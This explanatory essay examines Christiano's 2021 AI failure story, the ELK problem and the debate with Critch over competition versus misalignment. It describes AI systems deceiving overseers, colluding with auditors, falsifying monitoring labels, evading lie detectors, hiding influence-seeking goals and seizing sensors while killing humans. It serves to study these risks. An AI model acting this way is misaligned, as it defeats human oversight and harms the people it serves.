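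Invented numbers can illustrate what they lose. Suppose 1 case in 100 is a real danger, and a watchdog flags 90% of real dangers and 5% of harmless cases. Out of 10,000 cases, it flags 90 of the 100 real dangers and 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases, so about 15% of its 585 alarms are real. Investigators who can recognize a real danger will still find one for every six or seven alarms they follow up.

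Now suppose the watchdog starts flagging 90% of real dangers and 90% of harmless cases. It still catches 90 real dangers, but it also raises 8,910 false alarms. An alarm therefore leaves the chance of danger at 1%. The chance is also 1% when there is no alarm, since 10 of the 1,000 unflagged cases are real dangers. Anyone who looked only at the share of real dangers it catches would think the watchdog worked as well as before.

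A watchdog's usefulness depends on how much more likely it is to flag a real danger than a harmless case. At first it is 18 times as likely, but later it is equally likely to flag either. If two of the early watchdogs make independent mistakes, a case that both flag has about a 77% chance of being real. With the later watchdogs, the chance would stay at 1% however many flagged the case. Even the early pair might do less well in practice, because systems trained in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes.

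The auditors in the story are equally uninformative. Some always report that there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. When people take a factory apart, they find huge numbers of robots and components they can't make sense of. They can trace a machine along its supply chain without learning what it is for.

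As long as warnings are informative, people can close one dangerous factory and leave the rest running. Once they no longer are, people can either heed every warning, which would mean shutting down much of the economy, or ignore them all. In the story, people grow numb and ignore them.

Christiano raised this problem again in 2026, when he returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that one way existing alignment research might fail is that people could be unable to tell AI assistants that have found a real threat from ones raising false alarms.

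### Could other AI systems help?

Security AIs in the story don't expose the preparations for seizing the cameras, because people couldn't recognise the plot as bad even with help.

When a reader asked how that could be, Christiano suggested that the plot might involve tiny machines that behave in complicated ways or are built covertly by other machines. Computer systems might interact in ways that no human can work out. AI systems might design new AI systems that people can judge only from predictions of their behavior. Testing any of this by brute-force simulation or experiment might be impractical without leaps of intuition that only machines can make.

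An AI inspector can be rewarded for exposing the plot only if someone can confirm its report. When nobody can, training rewards true accusations no more than invented ones, so it does not favor honest reports.

Current models sometimes fail as inspectors even under easier conditions. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes simulations in which frontier models misbehaved, including by falsifying labels for AI monitoring. But training can help. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) taught agents to report their own covert misbehavior, which cut undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56% to 6%. These researchers could check what the models had done, which the people in Christiano's story cannot.

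Wei Dai asked why safety researchers in the story don't use AI to solve alignment. For example, AI advisers could propose better training methods and criticise each other's proposals, as in debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Christiano replied that the researchers do this, but that it wasn't clear whether it would change the main dynamic. When Wei Dai asked what had happened when they tried, Christiano answered that the AI systems in the story are already the product of such methods, or of better ones that people had thought of by then.

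Christiano saw a reasonable chance that alignment would prove intractable, so his story assumes that alignment research fails. He thought it more likely, though, that AI systems would have time to solve alignment or help people move to a new world order before events became incomprehensible.

### The seizure of the sensors

By the last stage of the story, people and their machines have become very good at preventing visible disasters. If a machine were going to seize power in a way that cameras would capture, people would see it in the forecasts and stop the machine. A takeover can therefore succeed only if no report ever records it.

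Machines then insert security flaws into the sensors and disrupt communications. They destroy some sensors, moving too fast for anyone to detect them easily. They seize datacentres and replace the training data with images of perfect news, and they stop or kill humans who try to intervene. They have to be this thorough because people might use a single surviving camera to discover the rest of the tampering.

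In his 2023 talk, Christiano explained why many systems might turn on people at about the same time. One misbehaving system isn't generally a problem, because other systems would oppose it or alert humans. As long as people can correct any misbehavior, every system does best by behaving well, whatever it is trying to achieve. Once AI systems could win by acting together, it makes sense for each to join in if it expects the others to.

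Christiano compared this to a human revolt or coup. A war or other shock could weaken human control enough for some AI systems to revolt, and each system that joined would make success look more likely to the rest.

A long record of good behavior is weak evidence of safety, because until a joint takeover is possible, systems that are trying to help and systems that are only avoiding correction could have the same record. Christiano said that AI systems would eventually be able to take over in his optimistic futures too, but in those futures people wait until they have good reason to be confident that the systems wouldn't try.

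The point of no return in the story therefore probably comes before the seizure, when the machines first become able to defeat attempts to correct them. At that point, people may still have full legal authority over the machines and may not have tried to use it. Until the seizure, governments could at least order a joint shutdown and find out whether the machines complied. Afterwards, nobody can enforce a shutdown or reliably check whether it worked.

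When a reader asked what happens to people, Christiano replied that he thought the machines would most likely kill them incidentally while taking the sensors, or set aside a negligible share of resources to keep them alive and happy but powerless. He wrote in the story that there was no sudden event experts could have avoided had they known about it. That is plausible for the final stage, but governments that had foreseen it years earlier could have agreed to stop deploying such AI.

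Christiano described a less dramatic default scenario to Filan. Humans would be like a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever happens, and the rich person never learns whom to hold accountable.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

People in the story would need better cameras much less if they could ask the machines whether the pictures were real and get honest answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu that ARC published in December 2021, turned getting such answers into a technical problem, known as ELK.

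"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system, built much like the unaligned benchmark, that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and the system chooses actions that lead to footage people like. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good.

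To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have inferred that the real diamond would be gone. This is the latent knowledge people want to extract. Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install many independent cameras as well, but worried that sophisticated plans would defeat the cameras. They also considered it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

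Their simplest proposal was to attach a "reporter" to the predictor and train it to answer questions about the vault. People would train it on easy cases, where they were sure of the answers, and hope that it went on answering honestly in hard ones. Two very different reporters could pass this training:

- A direct translator reports what the predictor has worked out about the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage, and reports that.

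A model that reports what it knows and a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would give, agree whenever people judge correctly. They differ when tampering would fool people. If the people who label the training examples ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. The financial adviser's training in Christiano's story left the same ambiguity between reporting the truth and saying what people would believe.

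The report also answers Wei Dai's question more fully than Christiano's comments did. Even if debate and similar methods improve people's understanding as much as anyone could hope, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, might still acquire some knowledge much more efficiently than people and their assistants could through anything like science.

For example, the vault's AI might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look innocent to humans. Assistants might eventually explain the trick, but only with far more computing power. An honest system would then need much more computing power than the unaligned benchmark, and Christiano and colleagues were looking for one that needed only slightly more.

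They also considered penalising a reporter according to how much computation must take place before it can answer. This might favour the direct translator, because the predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it computes the final footage. But a dishonest reporter could answer sooner than an honest one if a robber tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor may then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether he takes it.

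Christiano and colleagues were mainly interested in plain questions, such as whether a complicated factory in Tanzania was making nanodrones to kill everyone. Nobody they had spoken to was content with a future in which people couldn't answer that question. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was solvable in the worst case, meaning no matter how training shapes the system internally, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

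### Research on the problem since 2021

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to submit solutions in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which described the problem as unsolved in the worst case. For every training strategy ARC had considered, its researchers could describe a model that would give clearly bad answers even though it had learned enough to give better ones. ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, still aimed to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which someone tampers with the cameras.

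In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that developers who give feedback only on a system's behavior can't be certain of getting an honest system, even if all their feedback during training is correct. In one example, engineers train a system to judge whether code works, using only code they can assess correctly. The system might learn to report whether the code works, or whether an engineer would think it does. Both rules score perfectly in training, but they give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineers to notice.

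They also proved a stronger result for evaluators whose mistakes a system can learn to predict. In that case, any system that performs optimally in all circumstances will imitate the evaluators instead of answering honestly.

The theorem about correct feedback rules out certainty that a system is honest, but it doesn't give the probability that the system is dishonest. It applies only to training methods that don't distinguish between equally capable systems. A method that examines a system's internal workings might be able to favor the honest one.

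Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tried to read a model's knowledge from its internal states. The method comes from a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto gave eight language models questions with candidate answers and measured which answer they recognised as correct. Balanced accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing, and recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew.

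That could help answer a simple question, such as whether the diamond is still there. But the readings are sometimes wrong, and Cundy and Gleave's experiments suggest that training a model against a lie detector can teach it to evade the detector.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, so that when deployed it can draw on its knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would want. Developers have no ideal evaluator to train it with, so they would rely on the model to generalize correctly from the oversight it was trained under.

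The Alignment Research Center is now trying to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do. Its immediate goal is for these explanations to give researchers a better understanding of a network's outputs than they can get by running it on random examples. Random examples might never include the rare situation in which a system could seize every sensor, but an explanation of why the system behaves well in training might reveal that it would behave differently in that situation.

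In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano described this plan as two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thought very likely. The other is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gave less than even odds. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

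He also guessed there was a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. If that happened, he expected people could probably gain months or years to find another approach, but not decades.

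## How the 2021 story differs from the 2019 account

Christiano had already described people gradually losing control of AI in *What failure looks like*, posted in March 2019. He described two processes that he considered the most important problems if researchers fail to solve intent alignment. In Part I, AI systems become so good at pursuing measurable goals that these goals displace what people really want. In Part II, systems that seek influence turn a widespread breakdown into a permanent loss of control. He thought failure would probably not look like the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else.

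### Part I: measurable goals

In Christiano's first example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because the advice can't be tested quickly. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over real resources.

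Machine learning widens this gap by searching through enormous numbers of strategies for the ones that score best. People try to harness it by choosing proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. The proxies work at first, but pursuing them eventually stops serving people's real aims. For example, police who have to reduce complaints end up hiding their failures and intimidating the people who complain. Companies end up profiting mostly through manipulation and theft. Advisers to investors who want to change the world end up only convincing them that they have changed it.

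For a while, people notice these problems, choose better proxies and restrict the worst abuses. Eventually this work also becomes too complicated for them, so it depends on trial and error and a measurable goal. People do get richer for a time, and intellectuals disagree about whether anything is wrong, because the systems' behavior looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Human values end up as one fairly weak force among many.

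A reader asked why AI would make this worse when organisations already chase whatever is easy to measure. Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that advanced AI would not necessarily be best at measurable goals, but said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong.

### Part II: systems that seek influence

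Christiano told a reader that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, which covers more than persuasion. Training tries out a huge number of ways for a system to think and keeps those that perform well. A system that wants influence will perform well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence, so its scores look the same as those of a system that only wants to do its job.

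Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One concern was that influence is useful for many different goals, while the goal the designers intend is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. If its grasp of the goal was still imperfect, though, further training could strengthen its desire for influence as easily as correct its goal. Christiano found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time despite a serious effort to prevent it.

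Such systems would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Overseers have to know something the systems don't, and once AI systems can outthink humans, people have to automate the oversight too. The automated overseers may seek influence themselves.

Influence-seeking systems behave well for as long as that serves them. Eventually, people depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover from many systems failing at once, which Christiano called a correlated automation failure. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster might start one. A few systems break down, and the disruption exposes others to conditions they never met in training, so they fail too. Frightened people make matters worse. The influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from taking control than from cooperating, and people can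 probably never get rid of them. Christiano also described a quieter version in which military leaders issue an order and find that it has no effect.

One reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and might therefore prevent one. The reader pointed out that humanity might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make such a day likely. Another reader replied that many military commanders seized power during China's warlord era without much coordination. The first reader thought coordinating against opposition would be difficult for systems that were each about as powerful as a company, and fairly easy for systems that were each as powerful as a country.

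### The two texts compared

The table sets both parts of *What failure looks like* beside the 2021 story.

| | 2019, Part I | 2019, Part II | 2021 story |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the systems want | "easily-measurable goals" | To "expand their own influence" | That "no problem ever got reported" |
| How competent society is | Popular reforms "won't be well-directed" | It may not respond without "a clear warning shot" | "we've done our job so well" |
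| Where rivalry appears | States that brake "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily" | "a conflict between states" may start the collapse | Stopping alone means "military irrelevance" |
| What regulation does | Companies end up "capturing regulators" | "immune systems" may themselves seek influence | Drone rules work: "we end up being pretty safe" |
| What warnings occur | "a vague sense that something has gone wrong" | A company may "take the money and run" | "some stumbles", which people fix |
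| When loss becomes irreversible | Perhaps at no "discrete point" that people recognise | When people "could not recover" from a correlated failure | Probably before the seizure, with everything "totally out of our hands" |
| How it ends | "going out with a whimper" | "going out with a bang" | Humans "either dead or totally disempowered" |

Society is much more capable in the 2021 story. In Part I of the 2019 account, lawmakers end up passing measures that seem to help only because they weaken people's ability to notice problems. The drone rules in the 2021 story do keep cities safe. A reader could blame the 2019 outcome on captured regulators and misdirected reform, but that explanation is much less convincing for the 2021 story, where people fix every problem they can understand.

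The 2021 story also takes up Christiano's suggestion, in Part II of the 2019 account, that a society good at stopping small failures might never see a medium-sized one. The frauds and the war game in the 2021 story are small failures of this kind, and people respond so well that they never get a larger warning.

Christiano took this further in his 2023 talk. If AI systems seized control of a country and developers then trained other systems not to do the same, those systems might learn that a takeover has to be bigger to succeed. He thought such a blatant incident was unlikely and expected milder ones, such as a system wrecking the server it runs on. People would need some imagination to see these as warnings of a takeover.

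Clarke and Martin, who compared several AI takeover scenarios in September 2021, pointed out that there are early warnings only if early systems are short-sighted. The AI system running the factory colludes with its auditors expecting to get away with it. If the factory and auditing systems could plan far ahead from the start, they would predict that they would probably be caught, and would wait until they were more powerful. The 2021 story would then lose its early warnings, and people would have less reason to build so many sensors.

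### Rivalry starts earlier in the 2021 story

The 2019 account already included the point that a country can't safely stop alone, but only in one sentence, where Christiano wrote that some states may really put on the brakes but will soon fall behind. He added that looking prosperous is one of the measurable goals the AI systems pursue. A government that slowed down would therefore be comparing itself with rivals that might be less prosperous than they looked, and it might overestimate how much it had lost by being cautious.

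In 2021, Christiano expanded this sentence into much of the plot. The rivals are the United States and China, and the race begins before anyone wants to stop.

Rivalry plays a different role in Part II of the 2019 account, where a war between states is one of several shocks that could start the final collapse. In the 2021 story, the systems take over in peacetime.

### A violent ending without hidden goals

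The most important change is the cause of the violence. In Part I of the 2019 account, AI systems pursue the goals people gave them, and people lose their influence without violence. In Part II, the violence comes from systems that have learned different goals and hidden them. The 2021 story combines systems like those in Part I with an ending closer to Part II. Its systems try to make things look good to people, because that is what their training rewarded. They kill or disable humans because anyone who could still inspect the world might report a problem.

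Christiano had considered this possibility in 2019 and largely set it aside. A commenter complained that readers of Dylan Matthews's Vox article about the 2019 account would think it involved no robot armies taking control. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of Part II, but did not consider them a short-term concern in Part I. He thought developers could probably train systems to take actions that lead to videos people find acceptable, and that such systems would avoid killing people. He saw a failure of inner alignment as the only reason to worry about an AI killing everyone.

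The commenter reminded Christiano that the AI in his unaligned benchmark tampers with its camera to get better videos. Christiano replied that most plausible ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate steps, and that a weaker AI could recognise hints of corruption in those steps and give the system a low score. He thought this protection would fail eventually, but "quite late".

The 2021 story is about the late stage at which the systems find a way to tamper without leaving a trace. The mechanism is therefore consistent with what Christiano said in 2019, but here he follows it to its end, without suggesting that this ending is likely.

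The endings are also closer in time than they look. Part I ends with humans spreading through the stars, but Christiano told the same commenter that this closing sentence was the most misleading thing in it. He expected a robot takeover soon after people lost the ability to steer society, perhaps within about a year.

Another reader later argued that Part I had a gap, because an AI system that the economy can't do without may be hard to ban, but people can still repair it. YouTube, for example, changed a recommendation algorithm that had maximised clicks so that it learned from human feedback. On this view, bad proxies can cause a permanent disaster only if something stops people from making such repairs. Christiano replied that he regarded the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking was the main way the problem would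 become permanent.

The seizure of the sensors fills this gap in the 2021 story. The systems in that story seek power to protect good reports, whereas those in Part II of the 2019 account seek it for goals that training never intended. Clarke and Martin thought that machines fighting humans over sensors could be hard to distinguish from machines suppressing human opposition for their own reasons.

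Christiano still considered hidden goals in 2021. In his notes on the story, he called its failures an important input into "treachery", meaning that a system behaves well in training to gain power for some other purpose. He explained to a reader that people would deploy many AI systems to prevent treachery, and that if people could follow events well enough to avoid the failure in the story, they could probably avoid being betrayed too. He made a possible exception for cascading failures across civilisation, which is the danger in Part II.

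By 2023, Christiano had combined the two routes. In his talk, he described some systems that corrupt measurements to get a high score and others that score well only so that training will not change their real goals. He thought the two dangers together made a takeover more plausible than either alone, and he presented this combination as the most likely route to catastrophe. It includes both the 2021 story's training on results and Part II's sudden shock.

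### Does the 2021 story need more competitive pressure?

In their 8 September 2021 comparison of seven scenarios, Clarke and Martin classified Part I and the 2021 story as slow, multipolar failures of outer alignment, and Part II as a slow, multipolar failure of inner alignment. They also ranked the slow, multipolar scenarios by how far the AI systems' goals depart from what people want. Part I departed least, followed by the 2021 story, Critch's Production Web (in which companies' AI systems maximise output), and Part II.

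Clarke and Martin concluded that the 2021 story needs somewhat more competitive pressure than Part I, or somewhat faster progress. But Martin's follow-up later that month, written with Clarke's help, concluded that the 2021 story assumes weaker pressure than Part I.

The first conclusion rests on how many accidents people see. Clarke and Martin thought the 2021 systems had a poorer training objective, so training would penalize fewer of their accidents and more would happen in the real world. They also assumed that people were equally ready to act on an accident in both accounts. If people in the 2021 story see more accidents, are just as ready to respond, and still don't stop, they must have a stronger reason to carry on or less time to react.

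People in the 2021 story put much more coordinated effort into fixing mistakes than people in Part I do. In his follow-up, Martin took this as a sign that they were under less pressure to cut corners, assuming that pressure affects safety effort in the same way in both stories. The 2021 story still ends worse, so he inferred that its alignment problem must be less "hackable", meaning that short-term fixes do less to solve it.

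The disagreement is partly about what pressure means. Clarke and Martin explained why people don't stop using AI, while the follow-up explained how much they spend on making it safer. A firm can be under great pressure not to stop and still spend freely on safety. Suppose audits cost a firm 2% of its income and prevent frauds worth 5%, while giving up AI would cost it 60%. The firm buys the audits and keeps the AI. It would do the same if giving up AI cost only 20%, so we can't infer much from its spending on audits about how hard it would be to stop.

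This weakens the follow-up's argument, because people in the 2021 story choose safety measures that barely affect their competitiveness. The follow-up also cited Christiano's remarks that alignment is harder and society more competent in the story than he expected. But he was comparing the story with his expectations, not with Part I. Part I also describes a failure, whereas he had told a reader in 2019 that in his median outcome people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

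Clarke and Martin's original argument has a different weakness. They assume that each accident makes people more inclined to stop, but in the 2021 story people repair the fault and then trust the systems with more work. If there were more accidents of that kind, stronger pressure would not be needed to explain why deployment continues. In both texts, a country that stops alone is at a disadvantage, but the size of that disadvantage is not given in either, so there is no good basis for judging which text describes stronger pressure.

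### How much the 2021 systems can see

The claim about more frequent accidents depends on what Clarke and Martin called the "sensory window", meaning everything about the world that counts in training, including camera feeds, human ratings and statistics such as unemployment. They thought the window was large and well defined in Part I, but smaller and less well defined in the 2021 story, which would make it easier to fool. They also inferred from this that people would lose control sooner in the 2021 story and be less likely to survive. For Part I, they put the chance that the systems leave some humans alone at perhaps 50%.

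People in the 2021 story rely on many more channels of information than people in Part I of the 2019 account, which suggests they see more of what is happening. The measures in Part I include profits, complaints and reported life satisfaction, while the channels in the 2021 story range from satellites to audits of the auditors.

Measuring too little does explain the failures at the beginning of the story, when the financial adviser and the war-game drones cheat. The trainers then measure more, and their measurements are broadest shortly before the end.

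Clarke and Martin may have been thinking of how easily the systems could falsify what comes through the window, rather than how much it covers. Even a very wide window is easy to falsify if the systems control all of it. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of corrupting any one camera. If there are a hundred independent cameras, its chance of corrupting them all is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the same machines built and connect all the cameras, the system may need to succeed only once, so its chance could be close to 90%. The 2021 story resembles the second case, because machines built the sensors and the network that carries their reports.

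The extra sensors probably delay the takeover, because the systems must become capable enough to leave no working camera behind. Christiano expected failure to come somewhat earlier in versions of the story where the systems don't need to capture the sensors. This suggests that people don't lose control especially early in the 2021 story, although Part I gives no date for comparison.

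## The argument over whether competition or misalignment causes the disaster

Competition and misalignment both contribute to the disaster in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Andrew Critch, whose post prompted Christiano to publish the story, put most of the blame on competition. Christiano blamed misalignment, and the two argued about it in 2021 in the comments under Critch's post. If the problem is that AI systems act against their owners' interests, researchers need to learn how to build ones that don't, but if rivalry pushes owners into giving up control, firms and governments need better ways to agree on restraint.

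### The Production Web

Critch told his story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and businesses that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster than people can, so they increasingly trade with each other. Eventually companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can supply all of each other's needs. Critch called this network the Production Web.

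The companies sell people many goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. The companies' board members can't tell whether the machines are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the factories and can't get past the factories' defences. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

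Critch also wrote variants that end the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate along with everyone else and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, a process that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example was a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than to hold one person back. Similarly, he thought aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough to stop the Production Web.

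In the comments, Critch described how a board could lose control of an automated chief executive that it trusts. At first the board meets with the AI regularly to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can get the rest to agree. Since the AI is following instructions, Critch saw the cause as a failure of bargaining between companies.

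### Would an aligned company lose?

Christiano thought this chief executive was misaligned. He wrote that a system is "a paradigm example of being misaligned" if it keeps him happy with each decision while drifting further from what he really wants, or if it takes his property and gives it back only if he checks on it every day. He would expect such behavior if people put existing machine learning in charge of a company without making any progress on alignment.

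Christiano also asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would do worse than its rivals. It would automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce just as efficiently, but spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other companies do to secure electricity. It would also have good reason to explain the danger to its board, because the approaching catastrophe would also harm its own aims. He found it mysterious that the shareholders in Critch's story end up with nothing.

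One reader questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even today. A company may raise its share price by polluting the place where a shareholder lives, or by ruining another company she owns shares in. An AI that faithfully pursued the share price could therefore harm all of the company's shareholders.

Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, whereas he meant it as a matter of degree. He warned against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero, not 1. The difference matters if small departures from what people want keep compounding. Critch allowed that a nearly aligned system might instead tend to become fully aligned, but he doubted it.

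Another comment suggested that the disagreement depends on how hard it is to correct the AI through board meetings. If a small team can correct it in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned, and a board that cancels the meetings is giving in to competitive pressure. If correcting it takes a large fraction of the effort spent training it, the AI was badly misaligned to begin with.

The 2021 story gives less support to Critch's explanation, because the people in it keep adding checks instead of cancelling them. With less competition, Critch's boards might go back to supervising their machines, but that would not help Christiano's auditors understand what they were looking at.

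### How much do human values cost?

Critch argued more generally that entities whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano thought they would win very slowly. If the average savings rate is 99% and his own is 95%, he wrote, by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold his share of the world "will have fallen by about half".

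He didn't say what model he was using. A simple one assumes that everyone's wealth earns the same return and grows in proportion to the share of income they save. If the economy grows by a factor *G*, someone who saves a fraction *s* when the average is *a* keeps this much of their original share:

*G*^(*s*/*a* − 1)

With Christiano's numbers, his share would fall to 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69%, of its original size. To lose half, he would have to save only about 91.5%, or the economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold.

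Christiano's figure is possible if the savings rate means the fraction of wealth, rather than income, that a person keeps each period. That person's share would then halve if the economy grew by about 73% per period, but at 10% growth it would fall to about 2%, which would support Critch. A savings rate normally refers to income, and on that definition Christiano overstated the loss, so his conclusion still holds.

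The result also depends on how much people need to spend. Suppose someone starts out spending 70% of their income. If they kept spending 70% while the average saver spent 1%, they would keep less than 0.2% of their original share after the same growth. If their spending stayed fixed while their income grew, they would keep about a third. The second case is closer to what Christiano had in mind, because he thought keeping people safe and maintaining their present quality of life would cost little in such a rich economy.

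The assumption of equal returns is harder to defend. A company that holds slow board meetings might save as much as its rivals but earn lower returns. If it grew half as fast, it would have only 1% of its original share by the time its rivals had grown 10,000-fold. The savings example is therefore a good reason to think that spending money on people is affordable, but it leaves out the returns a company could lose by keeping AI under control.

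Christiano acknowledged this gap. He thought the dynamics Critch described were too weak to matter unless "single-single alignment" (aligning one AI system with one person or organisation) turned out to be hard. In that case, companies may have to choose between a slow AI they can correct and a fast one they can't, and competition would push them towards the fast one.

### Would great powers stop in time?

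Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, gave competition a smaller role. He wrote that competitive pressures are the main reason people would give inadequately aligned systems "long enough leashes to bring catastrophe". But he found it very hard to see how Critch's story could happen without an extreme failure to align AI systems with the companies and governments using them.

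If alignment worked well enough that a government's AI didn't blatantly lie about an approaching extermination, the AI would tell the country's leaders that they were going to die along with everyone else. Shulman pointed out that the United States had an economy of more than $20 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. Countries this powerful have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

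Christiano thought there were few enough leading AI developers for them to bargain with one another, and that they could accept a large disadvantage from safety measures and still stay ahead of everyone else. This could change if AI let tiny firms and countries catch up before the leaders could prevent it. He also said that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

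The governments in the 2021 story don't have such advisers, though Christiano thought they could still have agreed to halt together.

One reader described a scenario in which leaders delegate military decisions to AI systems that mean well but are worse at bargaining than anyone realises. The systems sincerely recommend automatic commitments to retaliate, which set off a war that moves too fast for people to stop. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should be fairly good at forecasting this risk. The reader was less sure that leaders would notice a weakness in systems that outperformed people at so much else.

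Critch replied to Shulman that the leaders might never see a reason to bargain. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture comes to care more about efficient business than those values, but the change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. The subculture makes A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders are too weak to suppress the subculture, and B lets a similar one develop to keep up. The advantages add up over time, but each is too small for regulators to act on.

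Christiano asked why people who care only about power would win when people who care about human flourishing can also save and invest. Critch answered that the easiest way for others to gain influence would be to copy or invest in that power-seeking subculture. Its members across the world could then cooperate closely because they all wanted the same simple thing.

Christiano tested this on the example of widget makers in the United States and China. An American company that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose out to one that charged for them, and charging also benefits the United States. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies serving human owners could make the same deal, so it gives the power-seekers no special advantage. The people in Critch's subculture also have technology that does what they want, so the story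 is partly about humans taking power from other humans.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed both stories in his Alignment Newsletter and thought they would be implausible if either failure were removed or made much less severe. Critch agreed. For the 2021 story, Shah's view is more convincing for misalignment than for competition, since most of the civilian boom could have happened without rivals.

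If a disaster needs both failures, people can choose to work on whichever is easier to fix. Christiano thought research on single-single alignment was the easiest way to make progress. Critch thought companies already had strong reasons to make AI do what they wanted, and that an extra researcher would do more good by working on cooperation. Shah guessed that alignment was the better choice for technical research, but that for any given person the difference mattered less than which subject interested them more.

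### *Gradual Disempowerment* reopens the question

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of civilisation even if each AI system carried out its own task as requested. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but would not if AI did the work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to respond to their citizens.

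Competition drives the process. Companies that keep strict human oversight fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, and countries put similar pressure on each other. The paper cites the Production Web as an earlier version of the same risk. Attempts to protect people can also weaken them. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a state that no longer needs their work.

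In this account, people could lose their influence without any machine lying or seizing a camera. They could receive accurate reports of the decline, unlike the people in the 2021 story, and still fail to stop it.

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt revived Christiano's argument against Critch. He doubted this failure was plausible if people could align AI with individuals at little extra cost. He argued that people could ask their AI systems whether a proposed change would leave them powerless. Shareholders, directors and officials want to keep their power, so they would reject such changes even without coordinating. Greenblatt was more worried that some people would use AI to take power from the rest.

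Christiano agreed that this was a good objection and said the outcome depended on how hard it is to coordinate. If coordination is very hard, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". In a related discussion, he asked whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He was uncertain whether AI diplomats would end an arms race or compete to make irrevocable threats that rule out a settlement. Shulman's optimism about great powers depends on the same question.

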